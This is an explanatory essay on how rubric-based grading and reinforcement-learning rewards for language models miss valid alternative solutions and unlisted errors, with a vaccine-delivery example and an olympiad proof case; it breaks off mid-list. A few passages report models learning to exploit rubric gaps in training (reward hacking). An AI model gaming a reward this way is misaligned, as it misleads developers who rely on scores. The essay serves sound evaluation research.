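# Why rubrics miss novel solutions and unforeseen errors from stronger models

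## What a rubric is and how it can be incomplete

A rubric is a list of criteria that someone writes before grading begins and then uses to score a piece of work. Teachers have long graded essays and exams this way, and AI developers now do the same with the output of large language models, such as medical advice, research reports, legal analysis and spreadsheets. Each criterion has a weight, a judge decides which criteria the output meets, and a formula turns those decisions into a score.

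Developers adopted rubrics because much of what they want from models can't be checked against a known answer. A program can check the result of a calculation or run tests on code, but it can't check a treatment plan that way. One alternative is rubric-free judging, in which a person or a model reads the whole output and gives it a mark. *The Rules of the Game* (2026), a survey not yet peer-reviewed, describes such marks from models as often unreliable and inconsistent. A rubric at least shows on which criteria an output lost points.

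The usual way to write a rubric is to imagine a really good answer and break it into independent yes-or-no checks, as Outlier's vendor guide *How to write rubrics that teach AI to think* recommends. For a question about the causes of inflation, the checks might be whether the response names at least three factors, whether it separates demand-pull from cost-push inflation, and whether it stays under 400 words. Every check comes from the answer the writer imagined.

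People or models can write rubrics. Clinician panels wrote the criteria for HealthBench, a widely used medical benchmark, according to *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026). AI companies have paid professionals of all kinds billions of dollars for such criteria, according to a magazine report on the blog beSpacific. In the two human-written collections used in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025), rubrics averaged only 10.4 criteria for everyday requests and 18.0 for expert problems in science and mathematics.

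The judge, too, may be a person, but at scale it is nearly always another language model. The rubric sets the standard and the judge applies it, but the two are easy to confuse because the result is a single score.

People use rubrics to evaluate models and to train them by reinforcement learning. In evaluation, they use the score to judge how good a model is. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and each attempt receives a number called the reward. The training procedure then adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely and those like the low-scoring ones less likely.

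Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *Rubrics as Rewards* how a rubric fits into that loop. For each question in medicine or science, they gave a strong model the question and a reference answer and had it write 7 to 20 criteria. The smaller model being trained, called the policy, wrote 16 answers to each question. A third model judged the answers against the criteria, and the resulting scores determined how the policy changed. No human read the answers during this process, so a fault in the criteria would have passed straight into the training signal.

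### From verdicts to a score

The arithmetic is a normalized weighted sum. In the version that Rezaei and colleagues use, the score $S$ of an output is

$$S = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{n} w_k\, g_k}{\sum_{k:\, w_k > 0} w_k}$$

Here $n$ is the number of criteria, indexed by $k$. The weight $w_k$ measures how much criterion $k$ matters, and is positive for something the output should have and negative for something it should not. The verdict $g_k$ is 1 if the judge finds that criterion $k$ holds for the output and 0 if not. The denominator is the sum of the positive weights only, so an output scores 1 if it meets all the positive criteria and none of the negative ones. An output that meets enough negative criteria can score below zero.

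*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses a variant that awards points for each listed fault the output avoids and divides by the sum of the weights' absolute values, which keeps the score between 0 and 1. For any one rubric, this score is the first score shifted and rescaled, so both rank answers in the same order.

In both versions, $S$ depends on the output only through the verdicts $g_1, \dots, g_n$. Two outputs with the same verdicts therefore get the same score, however much they differ in other ways.

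A rubric that adds up weighted scores gives credit for parts of a solution whether or not the whole thing works, and people who grade mathematics contests argue about whether to score this way. vEnhance (2024), who coaches contestants, recalls in *Against exploitable rubrics* that olympiad problems, marked out of 7, often gave 2 points for either half of a two-part solution and 7 for both. vEnhance complains that newer marking schemes (rubrics for a single mathematics problem) divide the 7 points among parts of the solution and add up the points earned. A contestant can then look for easy partial points instead of solving the problem.

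Some designs don't use an explicit sum. Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the full rubric and asking for one overall rating. That judge might mark an output down for something the rubric never mentions, so the example below, which relies on the sum, applies less strictly to that design.

### Two plans for one delivery

In an invented example, a charity asks for a plan to move 600 boxes of hepatitis B vaccine from a port to an inland clinic by Friday, for no more than £5,000. The rubric author pictures a refrigerated lorry, remembers that a bridge on the main road is closed, and writes four criteria worth 4, 3, 2 and 1 points. Two models submit plans.

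| Criterion | Points | Lorry plan | Rail plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boxes reach the clinic by Friday for no more than £5,000 | 4 | met | met |
| A refrigerated lorry carries the boxes | 3 | met | not met |
| The lorry takes the coast road, because the bridge is closed | 2 | met | not met |
| The plan names the person who will receive the boxes | 1 | met | met |
| **Score** | **10** | **10/10** | **5/10** |

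The lorry plan follows the route the author had in mind, but it sets the refrigeration to −20 °C, and freezing ruins this vaccine. The clinic will receive 600 boxes of unusable vaccine, on time and within budget. The plan still scores 10/10 because no criterion covers temperature.

Under the rail plan, the vaccine travels in a refrigerated wagon at 5 °C and arrives on Thursday for less money. The plan does everything the charity asked, but it scores 5/10 because it doesn't use a lorry or the coast road.

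The frozen vaccine is an *unlisted error*, a real fault that goes unpenalised because no criterion covers it. Temperature is the *omitted criterion*, something that matters to the quality of the output but is missing from the rubric. The rail plan's lost marks are a *false rejection*, in which a valid output loses marks because it does not match the criteria. "Rejection" is a little strong for a plan that keeps half its points, but a partial loss is enough to do harm in training. If both plans were among a policy's attempts, the update would favour the one that destroys the vaccine.

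Suppose the author had thought of freezing and added a criterion worth −5 for any plan that lets it happen. The lorry plan, which ruins every dose, would drop to 5/10 and tie with the rail plan, which works. They would tie because the new criterion doesn't correct the false rejection of the rail plan.

Unlisted errors like the one in the lorry plan also occur outside invented cases. Farrow and colleagues compare a medical answer that gives a safe dose with a copy in which the dose is multiplied by a hundred. The same judge, using the same rubric, gave the two answers indistinguishable scores.

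### Why a perfect judge would not help

Every verdict in the delivery example's table is correct, and a perfect judge would give the same scores of 10/10 and 5/10. *Judge error*, a wrong verdict on a criterion that is in the rubric, is a separate fault from incompleteness. If the lorry had cost £5,400 and the judge had checked only the date, awarding the four points for the first criterion would have been judge error.

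That slip is common. Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the judge used in training credited a criterion that three stronger models all rejected. In about a third of these cases, the criterion had two requirements and the judge credited it when the response met only one. *RubricBench* (2026) documents a related failure in model judges working from correct, human-written rubrics. The judges often identify the relevant criterion in their reasoning, but then trade it off against secondary qualities, such as good explanation, in their final decision.

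Better judges can reduce mistakes of this kind, but they don't make up for criteria the rubric omits. Occasionally a worse judge even gives a score closer to the plan's real quality. For example, a lenient judge might decide that a refrigerated wagon is close enough to a lorry and mark the lorry criterion as met for the rail plan. The judge would be wrong about the criterion but would raise a good plan's score from 5 to 8. Researchers commonly check a rubric-based grader by measuring how often judges agree on individual criteria, but high agreement is little evidence that the criteria were the right ones.

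A rubric can include a catch-all criterion, such as "the plan contains no serious errors". Freezing the vaccines would then fall under a listed criterion, and a judge who overlooked it would be committing judge error. The rubric's author would not have to foresee the fault, but the judge would have to spot it unaided, so the catch-all would work only about as well as the judge's own knowledge of vaccines allowed. In tests on pairs of correct and false medical answers, Farrow and colleagues found that how well a generic rubric separated the two varied substantially with the model doing the judging, and that the differences between judges narrowed as the rubrics became more specific.

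Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *RubricCraft*, draw nearly the same distinctions under other names. They call a criterion "unfair" when it fails attempts that satisfy the intent of the task, and a rubric "incomplete" when no criterion covers some difference that matters between attempts. The two faults have the same cause, though. The person who wrote the delivery rubric thought of neither the railway nor the thermostat, so it is reasonable to call her list incomplete in both cases.

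Hasanbeig and colleagues give an invented example in which the task is to add a column of totals to one sheet of a workbook and leave the other sheets alone. The rubric checks that the column exists, that the totals are right and that no other sheet has changed. An attempt that uses live formulas gets the same marks as one that pastes in the numbers as constants, which won't update when the data changes. They argue that nobody finds such a gap by reading the rubric, which looks complete until two different attempts are compared.

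### The objection and its two claims

The objection to rubrics, put as strongly as possible, makes two claims.

First, rubrics are incomplete because open-ended work can succeed or fail in more ways than anyone will write down. The score depends only on the listed criteria, so better judging can't recover what the list leaves out. The people who wrote criteria for Rezaei and colleagues followed a rule that the lists be "collectively exhaustive", but Rezaei and colleagues also write that rubrics made in advance "cannot realistically cover every unexpected (and desired) pattern". It is debatable whether such gaps are inevitable or just common. Models also learn to exploit the gaps during training, an effect Mahmoud and colleagues measured.

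The second claim is that incompleteness gets worse as the *capability gap* widens, meaning how much better the evaluated model is at the task than the rubric's author. An author who is better than the model knows most of the approaches it might take and has probably made its mistakes herself. Once the model is better, it can find approaches she has never seen, and the errors it still makes are more likely to be ones she wouldn't think of. She may not recognise them afterwards either. An author who knows that freezing ruins vaccines would see the problem with the lorry plan at once and add a line about temperature, but one who doesn't would agree with the 10/10 and change nothing. If this claim is right, rubric scores are least reliable for the most capable models, which people have the fewest other ways to check.

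The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives reasons to take the second claim seriously in a related setting, where AI agents do safety research. It expects agents to make errors unlike human mistakes, and it expects training to concentrate the surviving errors among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. It also expects some solutions to rest on arguments that humans cannot evaluate. These are reasoned predictions about human review in general. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, say that evaluation methods consistently trail behind the models they are meant to monitor. This describes the state of the field but does not establish that the lag grows with capability.

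The claim that rubrics are incomplete and the claim that they miss more as models get stronger need separate evidence. A researcher can test the first with any model, even one much weaker than the rubric's author, by planting a serious error in a good answer and checking whether the score changes, or by finding a correct answer that the criteria mark down. Such cases don't show whether the problem grows with model ability, however many there are. To test the second claim, a researcher has to score models of different ability with comparable rubrics and determine which outputs were good without relying on the rubric's author, which gets harder the further the models surpass the author.

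Whether a rubric gets worse as models improve depends on what is measured. Suppose a weak model makes 20 serious errors per hundred answers and the rubric catches 15 of them, while a stronger model makes 4 and the rubric catches none. The rubric's detection rate has fallen from 75% to zero, but the number of undetected errors has also fallen, from 5 to 4. Someone deciding how far to trust the score should worry about the first change, while a user of the model may care more about the second. False rejections could also rise or fall, since a stronger model might find more unusual solutions or might be better at guessing which solution the examiner expects.

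In many experiments with rubrics, the rubric's author is stronger than the model being graded. Gunjal and colleagues had GPT-4o and o3-mini write criteria from reference answers for a much weaker policy with 7 billion parameters. Any fault in those rubrics is evidence that rubrics can be incomplete, but it doesn't test whether they miss novel solutions and unforeseen errors from a model stronger than the author.

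## Why rubric authors cannot list every criterion in advance

University teachers usually know far more than the students they grade, but they still come across work that is good or bad for reasons their criteria don't mention. In *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, the education researcher Sadler (2009) argues that writing better criteria won't solve this problem. The paper covers open-ended work such as essays, designs and clinical consultations, where very different answers can be equally good. Teachers can grade such work analytically, criterion by criterion, or holistically, by judging the whole and then explaining their judgment.

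Sadler observes that teachers generally judge a piece of work as a whole while also judging it on each criterion, and that the two judgments sometimes differ. A teacher may think an essay brilliant although it isn't outstanding on every criterion, or mediocre although it does well on all of them. Sometimes the teacher can't explain the difference, and sometimes it clearly comes from a quality that was never on the list. Sadler treats the published list as an implicit contract with the students, so the teacher can't count the new criterion, however important it is.

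When a rubric omits something that matters, teachers often adjust the marks on the listed criteria until the total matches the grade they think the work deserves. Readers of the completed form then believe the listed criteria explain the grade, and nobody learns that something was missing. A model judge that scores each criterion honestly doesn't make this adjustment, so its total doesn't reflect whatever the rubric left out.

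### Why a longer list does not settle it

Sadler's main explanation is that any list of criteria is a sample from a larger pool. Published essay rubrics commonly contain 6 to 12 criteria, but one collection drawn from such rubrics had more than 50 and still wasn't exhaustive. Criteria can also matter in combination. Six criteria form 15 pairs and 42 larger groups, and a plain weighted sum doesn't account for any of them. Some qualities can't be listed at all, because experienced people recognise them but can't put them into words.

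The sampling argument is weaker for AI rubrics than for essays. Sadler's lists contain general qualities, such as coherence and originality, that must apply to every student's work, and the human graders who use them get tired. AI developers often commission a separate rubric for each task, and a model judge can work through 50 criteria if somebody pays for it. But Sadler argues that the more finely a grader divides a judgement, the harder it is to combine the parts into an overall view. His point about qualities that nobody can express also holds however long the rubric is. He thinks people are slowest to find words for such qualities in young fields that are producing new kinds of complex work.

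His evidence is thin, though, because he developed these observations in conversations with academics and gives no figure for how often a decisive criterion turns out to be missing. He finds the criteria wanting compared with holistic grading, but he lists faults in holistic grading too. A middling essay can get a lower mark when it follows a run of excellent ones, and graders' knowledge of a student's personality can influence the mark. He also concedes that nobody can establish the "true" grade independently. When a teacher's overall impression conflicts with the criteria, the impression may be wrong. It is harder to dismiss if the teacher can name and defend a missing criterion than if they only have a vague feeling that the essay deserved better.

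Sadler also proposes a stringent test of whether a list of criteria is sufficient. An assessor tries to find or create work that is undoubtedly outstanding but doesn't excel on every criterion, then work that is strong on every criterion but isn't good. The list passes only if both searches fail. The first search can reveal false rejections, and the second can reveal unlisted errors. The rail plan and the lorry plan show that the delivery rubric fails on both counts. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, because the person searching may have the same blind spots as the rubric's author.

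### Too narrow and too broad at once

In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), the psychologist Samuel Messick describes these two faults as the main threats to the meaning of a score. He uses "construct" for the quality a test is meant to measure. In *construct underrepresentation*, the test is too narrow and leaves out important parts of the construct. In *construct-irrelevant variance*, scores differ for reasons unrelated to the construct. For example, difficult wording in a science exam lowers the marks of poor readers who know the science, and a famous passage in a reading test raises the marks of people who already know it. Messick writes that both threats are present in all assessments, but he states this as a principle and does not try to measure it.

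Unlisted errors, such as the frozen vaccine, come mainly from underrepresentation. Irrelevant variance is the main source of false rejections. The rail plan, for example, lost marks over the lorry and the coast road, which did not affect whether usable vaccine would reach the clinic.

The match isn't exact, because underrepresentation can lower scores as well as raise them. Messick warns that people may score badly because a test gives them no chance to show a relevant ability. The rail plan would have delivered a day early and under budget, but no criterion gave credit for either.

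What counts as irrelevant also depends on the purpose of the score. Messick gives the example of skill in communicating mathematical ideas, which is arguably irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge but relevant to a test of what American mathematics teachers call mathematical power. If the charity had wanted to know whether a planner could organise road transport, the lorry criterion would have been fair. So it makes little sense to call a rubric complete without saying what somebody intends to conclude from the score.

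*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) applies Messick's distinction to rubrics for AI systems. The researchers took 60 rubrics written by human experts, damaged copies of them in known ways, and checked whether 17 statistics revealed the damage. One statistic, the content validity ratio, measures how many members of an expert panel consider a criterion essential. The panelists in this study were personas played by GPT-5.5, which is a weakness. When the researchers deleted half the criteria from a rubric, its average ratio stayed high because the remaining criteria were still essential.

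The deletions did lower the number of criteria, but Aich and colleagues could notice this because they had the original rubrics for comparison, whereas an author reviewing her only draft has nothing to compare it with. The experiment also assumed the original rubrics were sound, so it couldn't show what those experts had left out.

### Criteria drift

People think of some criteria only when they see the work. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) observed this in *Who Validates the Validators?*, a study of nine people with experience building software around language models. GPT-3.5-Turbo had picked out up to three well-known people or other entities from each of 100 tweets and described each one in a sentence. It had been instructed not to extract hashtags. Participants had up to 40 minutes to assemble automatic checks that would separate good outputs from bad.

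The nine participants used a tool called EvalGen. In its usual sequence, GPT-4 reads the model's instructions and proposes criteria, which the user edits. The user then marks a sample of outputs as good or bad. For each criterion, EvalGen generates several checks, some in code and some as prompts for a model judge, and keeps the one that best agrees with the user's marks. Two participants chose to mark some outputs before settling on criteria, and the other seven started with the criteria.

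Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria after they saw kinds of bad output they hadn't anticipated. They also changed what existing criteria meant. For example, two participants had required every extracted entity to be a proper noun, but after seeing the outputs they decided it was enough if most were.

The rule about hashtags caused particular trouble. Some outputs kept a hashtag from the tweet, such as "#Nike", while others listed only the company name, "Nike". One participant wanted the name without the symbol, and another didn't want Nike extracted at all. EvalGen gave both the same check, which looked for the hashtag character and so suited only the first. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," said a third participant, who was unsure what the rule should be.

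People need criteria to grade outputs, but they work out their criteria by grading. Shankar and colleagues call this *criteria drift* and conclude that nobody can settle the criteria completely before looking at outputs.

That conclusion is too strong for a study of nine people and one task. The participants were trying out an unfamiliar tool in a short session, and someone who had spent a day on the criteria might well have foreseen the hashtags. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have produced a final list, because the participants kept adapting their criteria to the outputs they saw, but the study was too short to test this.

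However, eight of the nine participants in the study were pleasantly surprised by how well GPT-4's suggested criteria, which it generated from the instructions alone, matched what they wanted. They usually deleted some and added one or two of their own. This suggests that for a simple task, an author can write most of a good list before seeing any outputs.

Of the two kinds of drift, adding a criterion is stronger evidence against fixed rubrics than relaxing one, because a participant who adds a criterion has found something missing from the list. A participant who relaxes "all" to "most" may have understood the task better, or may have lowered the standard to suit a mediocre model. A list fixed in advance gives some protection against lowering the standard, so not every change of mind counts against rubrics.

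### Contracts and the terms nobody writes down

Lawyers and economists have long studied a similar problem in contracts. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare the reward that a designer sets for an AI system with a contract between an employer and a worker. A complete contract would specify what the worker receives for every action in every possible circumstance. Real contracts specify far less. In one of their examples, a buyer agrees to pay $200 for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday. The parties surely didn't mean that the buyer must pay for rotten peas, or that the seller must deliver after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, but the agreement states neither exception.

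Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield list reasons why contracts have gaps. People can't think of every circumstance, and even when they can, working out and drafting the extra terms may cost more than it is worth. Some conditions can't be described clearly or proved to a court. Sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose because they expect to renegotiate, or to let a court decide, once they know more. Most of these reasons have a counterpart in reward design, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that faulty rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". Their conclusion is about rewards in general, which include rubric scores used in training.

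Much of this argument is about cost, so it is a weaker claim than impossibility and easier to defend. An author who could think of a thousand criteria might still sensibly stop at twenty. But a richer or more worried developer could pay to have the missing criteria written.

A longer contract can also be worse than a shorter one. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite work by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom on jobs where an employer can measure only some of the tasks. Paying teachers by their pupils' test scores draws effort away from teaching that the tests don't measure, so a fixed salary may work better. By the same reasoning, adding easily checked criteria to a rubric could make it a worse training signal if the important qualities remain unlisted.

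Incomplete contracts still mostly work because courts and custom supply the missing terms, and both parties know this when they sign. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield illustrate this with a robot that is rewarded only for moving boxes across a room. When somebody puts a vase in its path, the robot knocks it over. A human worker whose contract mentions only boxes will walk round the vase, because she expects to pay for the damage, lose her job or feel ashamed.

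When a model judge applies a rubric and a formula adds up the verdicts, nobody can fill gaps in the rubric the way a court fills gaps in a contract. The judge has seen the output, which the rubric's author hadn't, but it has no authority to add a criterion. An overall rating or a catch-all criterion gives the judge some of a court's discretion, within the limits of its own knowledge. Courts also rely on somebody to bring a complaint. In training, a policy may produce thousands of vaccine delivery plans that nobody carries out, so no clinic receives ruined vaccine and sues.

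The evaluated model might fill some gaps itself. The robot in the example has no information about vases, whereas a large language model has been trained on a great deal of human writing about fragile objects and spoiled medicines, and may avoid such harms without a criterion for them. This makes the comparison less bleak than it looked in 2018. The human worker, however, has a continuing reason to take care, because carelessness has consequences for her. Under an incomplete rubric, carelessness about an unlisted matter does not lower the model's reward, so the reward does nothing to preserve whatever care the model started with.

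Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution will require AI systems that can work out what a community would consider wrong in a given situation. They don't think designers can achieve this by writing the norms into the reward. A robot carrying boxes might be right to break a vase in its path if the boxes hold medical equipment that trauma patients urgently need, but wrong if those patients regard the vase as sacred. An author who adds the criterion "do not break the vase" fixes one omission but then has to foresee the exceptions to it.

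None of these arguments depends on the person setting the criteria being less capable than whoever does the work. Sadler's teachers knew more than their students, and the participants in Shankar and colleagues' study could have picked the names out of the tweets by hand. An employer who forgets about the vase can usually carry boxes too. The arguments therefore support the claim that rubrics are incomplete, but they don't settle whether rubrics miss more as models improve. A more capable author would presumably foresee more, but she would still have to decide when to stop writing, and she might still be unable to put some of what she knew into words.

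### When a list can be nearly complete

Rezaei and colleagues' rule that a list be "collectively exhaustive" literally means that it must include everything relevant to the quality of an answer. The rule is sensible as an instruction because it encourages authors to keep looking after they have written down the obvious criteria. The danger comes when someone assumes that the finished rubric is in fact exhaustive.

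For some tasks, rubric authors may be able to list nearly every criterion. Sadler excludes one group of such tasks from his argument. For example, students might have to devise a method for solving a class of technical problems, and the teacher assesses whether it works, how efficient it is and how well it handles difficult cases. Sadler accepts that these criteria "effectively exhaust" what quality means here, assuming that nothing else about the method matters. The students can still design any method they like, so a task can be open to unusual solutions and have a nearly complete rubric, as long as the criteria concern results and don't prescribe a method.

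The delivery rubric could have followed this pattern. If its author had awarded the points for getting usable vaccine to the clinic by Friday within the budget, without mentioning lorries or roads, the rail plan would have scored full marks. The lorry plan would have lost points, but only if the judge knew that freezing ruins the vaccine. A judge reading a plan has to predict its results, whereas Sadler's teacher can run the method and measure them.

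Rubric authors are most likely to list nearly every criterion when the purpose of the task defines quality and the judge can observe the result. It also helps if the output affects little beyond what the criteria cover, and if people have done the task often enough to know how it goes wrong. A program that sorts numbers for a classroom exercise fits this description well. The same program in a bank's payment system fits it less well, because other engineers have to maintain the code and attackers may probe it. Even in the classroom, the teacher has to think of the difficult cases to test, and may overlook one just as they might have when writing criteria.

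A good list of criteria for a narrow task doesn't guarantee accurate grading. In a separate test by Shankar and colleagues, GPT-3.5-Turbo extracted details such as symptoms and medication from 84 transcripts of doctor-patient calls, and two of the researchers graded every output by hand. They then used EvalGen to build checks for three criteria: output length, the presence of six required fields and the absence of personal information. The checks caught only a third of the 27 bad outputs. Personal information was on the list and was a common fault in those outputs, so judge error probably explains much of the shortfall.

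A similar test used 100 product descriptions, of which 49 were bad. Four checks based on criteria the researchers chose caught 73% of the bad descriptions. An automatic system that chose its own criteria produced nine checks, but these covered less of what mattered to the people grading and caught 49%. Each set of checks wrongly failed 39% of the good descriptions.

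## Valid solutions that fixed criteria reject

The rail plan lost marks because the rubric's author had a lorry in mind. People who write real rubrics often start from a known correct answer, called the *reference solution*, split it into steps and assign points to each step. This works well for an output that follows the same steps. But a reference solution only shows that its steps are enough to solve the problem, not that they are necessary. The rubric requires them for full marks, so an output that solves the problem without them scores lower.

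To show that a rubric falsely rejected an output, somebody has to establish, without using the rubric, that the output was valid. People could argue indefinitely about whether an essay or a treatment plan is valid. False rejections are easier to establish in mathematics and programming, because a mathematician can check each step of an unusual proof and a programmer can run an unusual program.

### The marking scheme for one olympiad problem

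*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) describes ProofBench, a collection of 435 graded proofs. Its 145 problems come from six competitions held between 2022 and 2025, including the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and the Putnam, an American undergraduate contest. OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1-0528 each wrote one proof per problem, and human experts scored every proof from 0 to 7, as olympiad graders do.

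Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a marking scheme for each problem from the problem statement and reference solutions. Its instructions were to treat the official solution as authoritative, divide it into checkpoints worth 7 points in total, and list arguments that earn no points and mistakes that lose points. The instructions allowed parallel sets of checkpoints where more than one approach was legitimate. Experts judged about 85% of the schemes reasonable and of high quality.

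The human graders used each grading scheme as a guide to the expected approach, but could give full marks to a proof that took a different one. Their scores are therefore a fair standard for testing automatic judges, though not a fully independent one, because the graders could see the scheme and consult a model's verdict. Two experts graded 41% of the proofs and agreed to within one point on 87.5% of those.

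Ma and colleagues print their grading scheme for Problem 2 of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). The problem concerns a polynomial $P$ of degree $n$ with real coefficients, whose roots are distinct and nonzero. For some $k$ smaller than $n$, every polynomial of degree $k$ that divides $P$ has at least one zero coefficient. The task is to prove that $P$ has a nonreal root.

The reference solution assumes that all the roots are real and derives a contradiction. It needs only $k+1$ of them. Leaving out one of these at a time gives $k+1$ polynomials of degree $k$, each of which must have a zero coefficient. The first and last coefficients can't be zero, so only $k-1$ positions remain, and two of the polynomials must have a zero in the same position. A short calculation then shows that the factor these two share has two zero coefficients in a row, which is impossible for a polynomial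 with distinct real roots. The reference solution proves this last fact in two ways, with Rolle's theorem and with Descartes' rule of signs.

The marking scheme uses the same approach. Its last checkpoint is "2pts for complete Rolle or Descartes proof", and the judge may accept either method because the reference solution happened to contain both.

A hypothetical contestant might argue in the opposite direction. She starts with the same $k+1$ polynomials and observes that the roots of any two of them interlace, meaning they alternate along the number line, apart from the ones they share. She proves that the roots still interlace after differentiation and that the two derivatives have no root in common. The coefficient of $x^m$ is zero exactly when the $m$-th derivative is zero at $x=0$, so at most one of the polynomials can have a zero coefficient in each position. Since there are $k-1$ positions,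 at most $k-1$ polynomials have a zero coefficient. At least two have none, which contradicts the assumption in the problem.

Her proof is complete. Under a literal reading of the scheme, it scores as follows.

| Checkpoint | Points | Interlacing proof |
|---|---|---|
| It is enough to consider $k+1$ roots | 1 | met |
| Two polynomials have a zero in the same position | 2 | not met |
| Their common part has two zero coefficients in a row | 2 | not met |
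| Proof by Rolle or Descartes that this is impossible | 2 | not met |
| **Score** | **7** | **1/7** |

She can't meet the second checkpoint, because her proof shows that no two polynomials share a zero position. A sensible grader would notice that her counting serves the same purpose as that checkpoint and that the interlacing argument serves the same purpose as the last two, and would award all 7 points. She loses six of those points when the grader reads the scheme literally.

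Partial results are harder to credit. Suppose another contestant notices that if $P$ has at least $2k-1$ real roots, then $k$ of them have the same sign, and that a polynomial whose roots all have the same sign has no zero coefficients. This settles every case with $n \ge 2k-1$ in two lines, including all cases with $k=1$ or $k=2$. The scheme offers 1 point for a complete proof of $k=1$ and lists nothing for going further. Experienced graders could reasonably disagree about whether he deserves 1 point or 3.

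Experts who reviewed the model-written schemes complained that partial credit usually followed the official solution and overlooked approaches that lead to weaker but still meaningful results. They gave the example of a 2024 olympiad problem for which the organizer, Evan Chen, had written his own scheme. The model had spread partial credit over the steps of the official solution, while Chen awarded it according to how strong a bound the contestant proved. Like Sadler's result-based criteria, Chen's allow any method. The reviewers doubted that a model would account for alternative strategies unless it was given examples.

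### How literally the judge reads the scheme

If judges reject many valid solutions because they read the criteria literally, telling them to be flexible should help. Ma and colleagues tested this with three sets of grading instructions, all of which included the reference solution and the marking scheme. Under NORM, the judge was told to follow the scheme but credit valid alternatives at equivalent checkpoints. Under STRICT, it had to keep to the scheme, and under BASIC, it received little guidance.

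| Judge | Instructions | Average error (points) | Within 1 point of experts | Bias (points) | Rank agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | NORM | 0.964 | 76.5% | −0.008 | 0.502 |
| o3 | STRICT | 1.095 | 72.8% | −0.304 | 0.457 |
| o3 | BASIC | 1.039 | 73.0% | +0.165 | 0.501 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | NORM | 1.342 | 62.7% | +0.626 | 0.529 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | STRICT | 1.231 | 67.4% | +0.316 | 0.475 |
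| Gemini 2.5 Pro | BASIC | 1.424 | 61.7% | +0.832 | 0.469 |
| o4-mini | NORM | 1.367 | 67.6% | +0.762 | 0.476 |
| o4-mini | STRICT | 1.266 | 69.2% | +0.396 | 0.443 |
| o4-mini | BASIC | 1.360 | 67.6% | +0.724 | 0.437 |

A positive bias means the judge scored proofs higher than the experts did. Rank agreement measures how closely the judge's ordering of the proofs for a problem matches the experts' ordering, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

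Moving from NORM to STRICT lowered every judge's scores by about a third of a point on average. o3 had almost no bias under NORM, so the change made its scores too low and less accurate. Gemini and o4-mini had scored too high, so the same reduction brought their scores closer to the experts'. Ma and colleagues conclude that a strong judge can apply a scheme flexibly, while a weaker one needs firmer rules to keep it from awarding undeserved points.

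The rank column complicates that advice, because STRICT lowered rank agreement for all three judges, including the two whose average error improved. When developers use scores to pick the best of several proofs, or to decide which attempts to reinforce, the order of the scores matters more than their overall level. A strict judge might look better calibrated and still be a worse guide for training. The differences are small, though. The 95% confidence interval on o3's average error under NORM is ±0.12 points, about the size of the gap between NORM and STRICT.

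The table doesn't show how many valid alternatives STRICT rejected, because nobody sorted the proofs by approach. A stricter judge also removes credit that weak proofs didn't deserve. The STRICT instructions could have been stricter, since they still said that the reference solution was not necessarily the only valid one. A judge with only a checklist might have done worse.

The choice of scheme also mattered. When Ma and colleagues had Gemini write a new set of schemes from the same reference solutions with the same prompt, o3's average error rose from 0.964 to 1.156, and with schemes written by o3 it was 1.196. Some of the increase may have occurred only because the experts relied on the original schemes when they set the scores. Still, a proof's score evidently depends in part on which steps the model happened to choose as checkpoints.

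The best grader Ma and colleagues built, ProofGrader, combines five runs of o3 under the NORM instructions. It scored 10.8% of the proofs more than a point too high and 12.2% more than a point too low. To look for the causes of wrong scores, they read 50 proofs on which at least two of the five runs had missed the experts' score by 2 points or more.

Three problems commonly led ProofGrader to score proofs too low. Models often try a wrong approach, start again and succeed, and ProofGrader penalized the finished proof for the abandoned attempt. It sometimes penalized a single flaw twice, once as a missed checkpoint and again as a deduction. It also penalized trivial slips too heavily. For example, o3 wrote a proof that used coordinates correctly but mislabelled a point, and ProofGrader treated everything after the mistake as unproved.

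None of the listed causes involves a valid method losing marks because it differed from the reference. The coordinate proof is the closest case, but the label caused the problem there, not the use of coordinates. This is some evidence that a strong judge with flexible instructions doesn't often reject alternative methods.

This evidence is limited because the models completed few proofs, so there were few unusual ones to reject. Even the best of the three models scored 6 or more on fewer than 30% of the problems. Newer models also far outperform these three. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a report on the MathArena platform for testing models on mathematics, states that the best model available just before the 2025 USAMO scored a little under 5% on it, while GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 contest. The 2025 grading results are therefore weak evidence of how judges treat proofs written by current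 models.

Resembling the reference could also raise a bad proof's score. Some of the proofs that ProofGrader scored too high had a false central claim, but their sections and lemmas were arranged much like the scheme.

### Matching a proof's steps to the checkpoints

To grade the six problems of the 2026 USAMO, the MathArena team had Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview write the marking schemes, following the method of Ma and colleagues. Some of the first drafts were so rigid that they excluded small variations on valid approaches, and the team revised most of the schemes by hand. Part of the rigidity was deliberate, since the team's prompt told Gemini to mention an alternative only if the official solution did, and never to add a solution of its own.

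The team relied on the judges to make up for this. In the grading prompt, the validity of the reasoning takes precedence, followed by any constraints in the problem itself. The marking scheme comes last and counts as advice. An "alternative-approach policy" then sets out what to do with a proof that takes another route:

1. If the method is different but valid, the judge looks for steps that play the same logical role as the checkpoints and awards the points for those.
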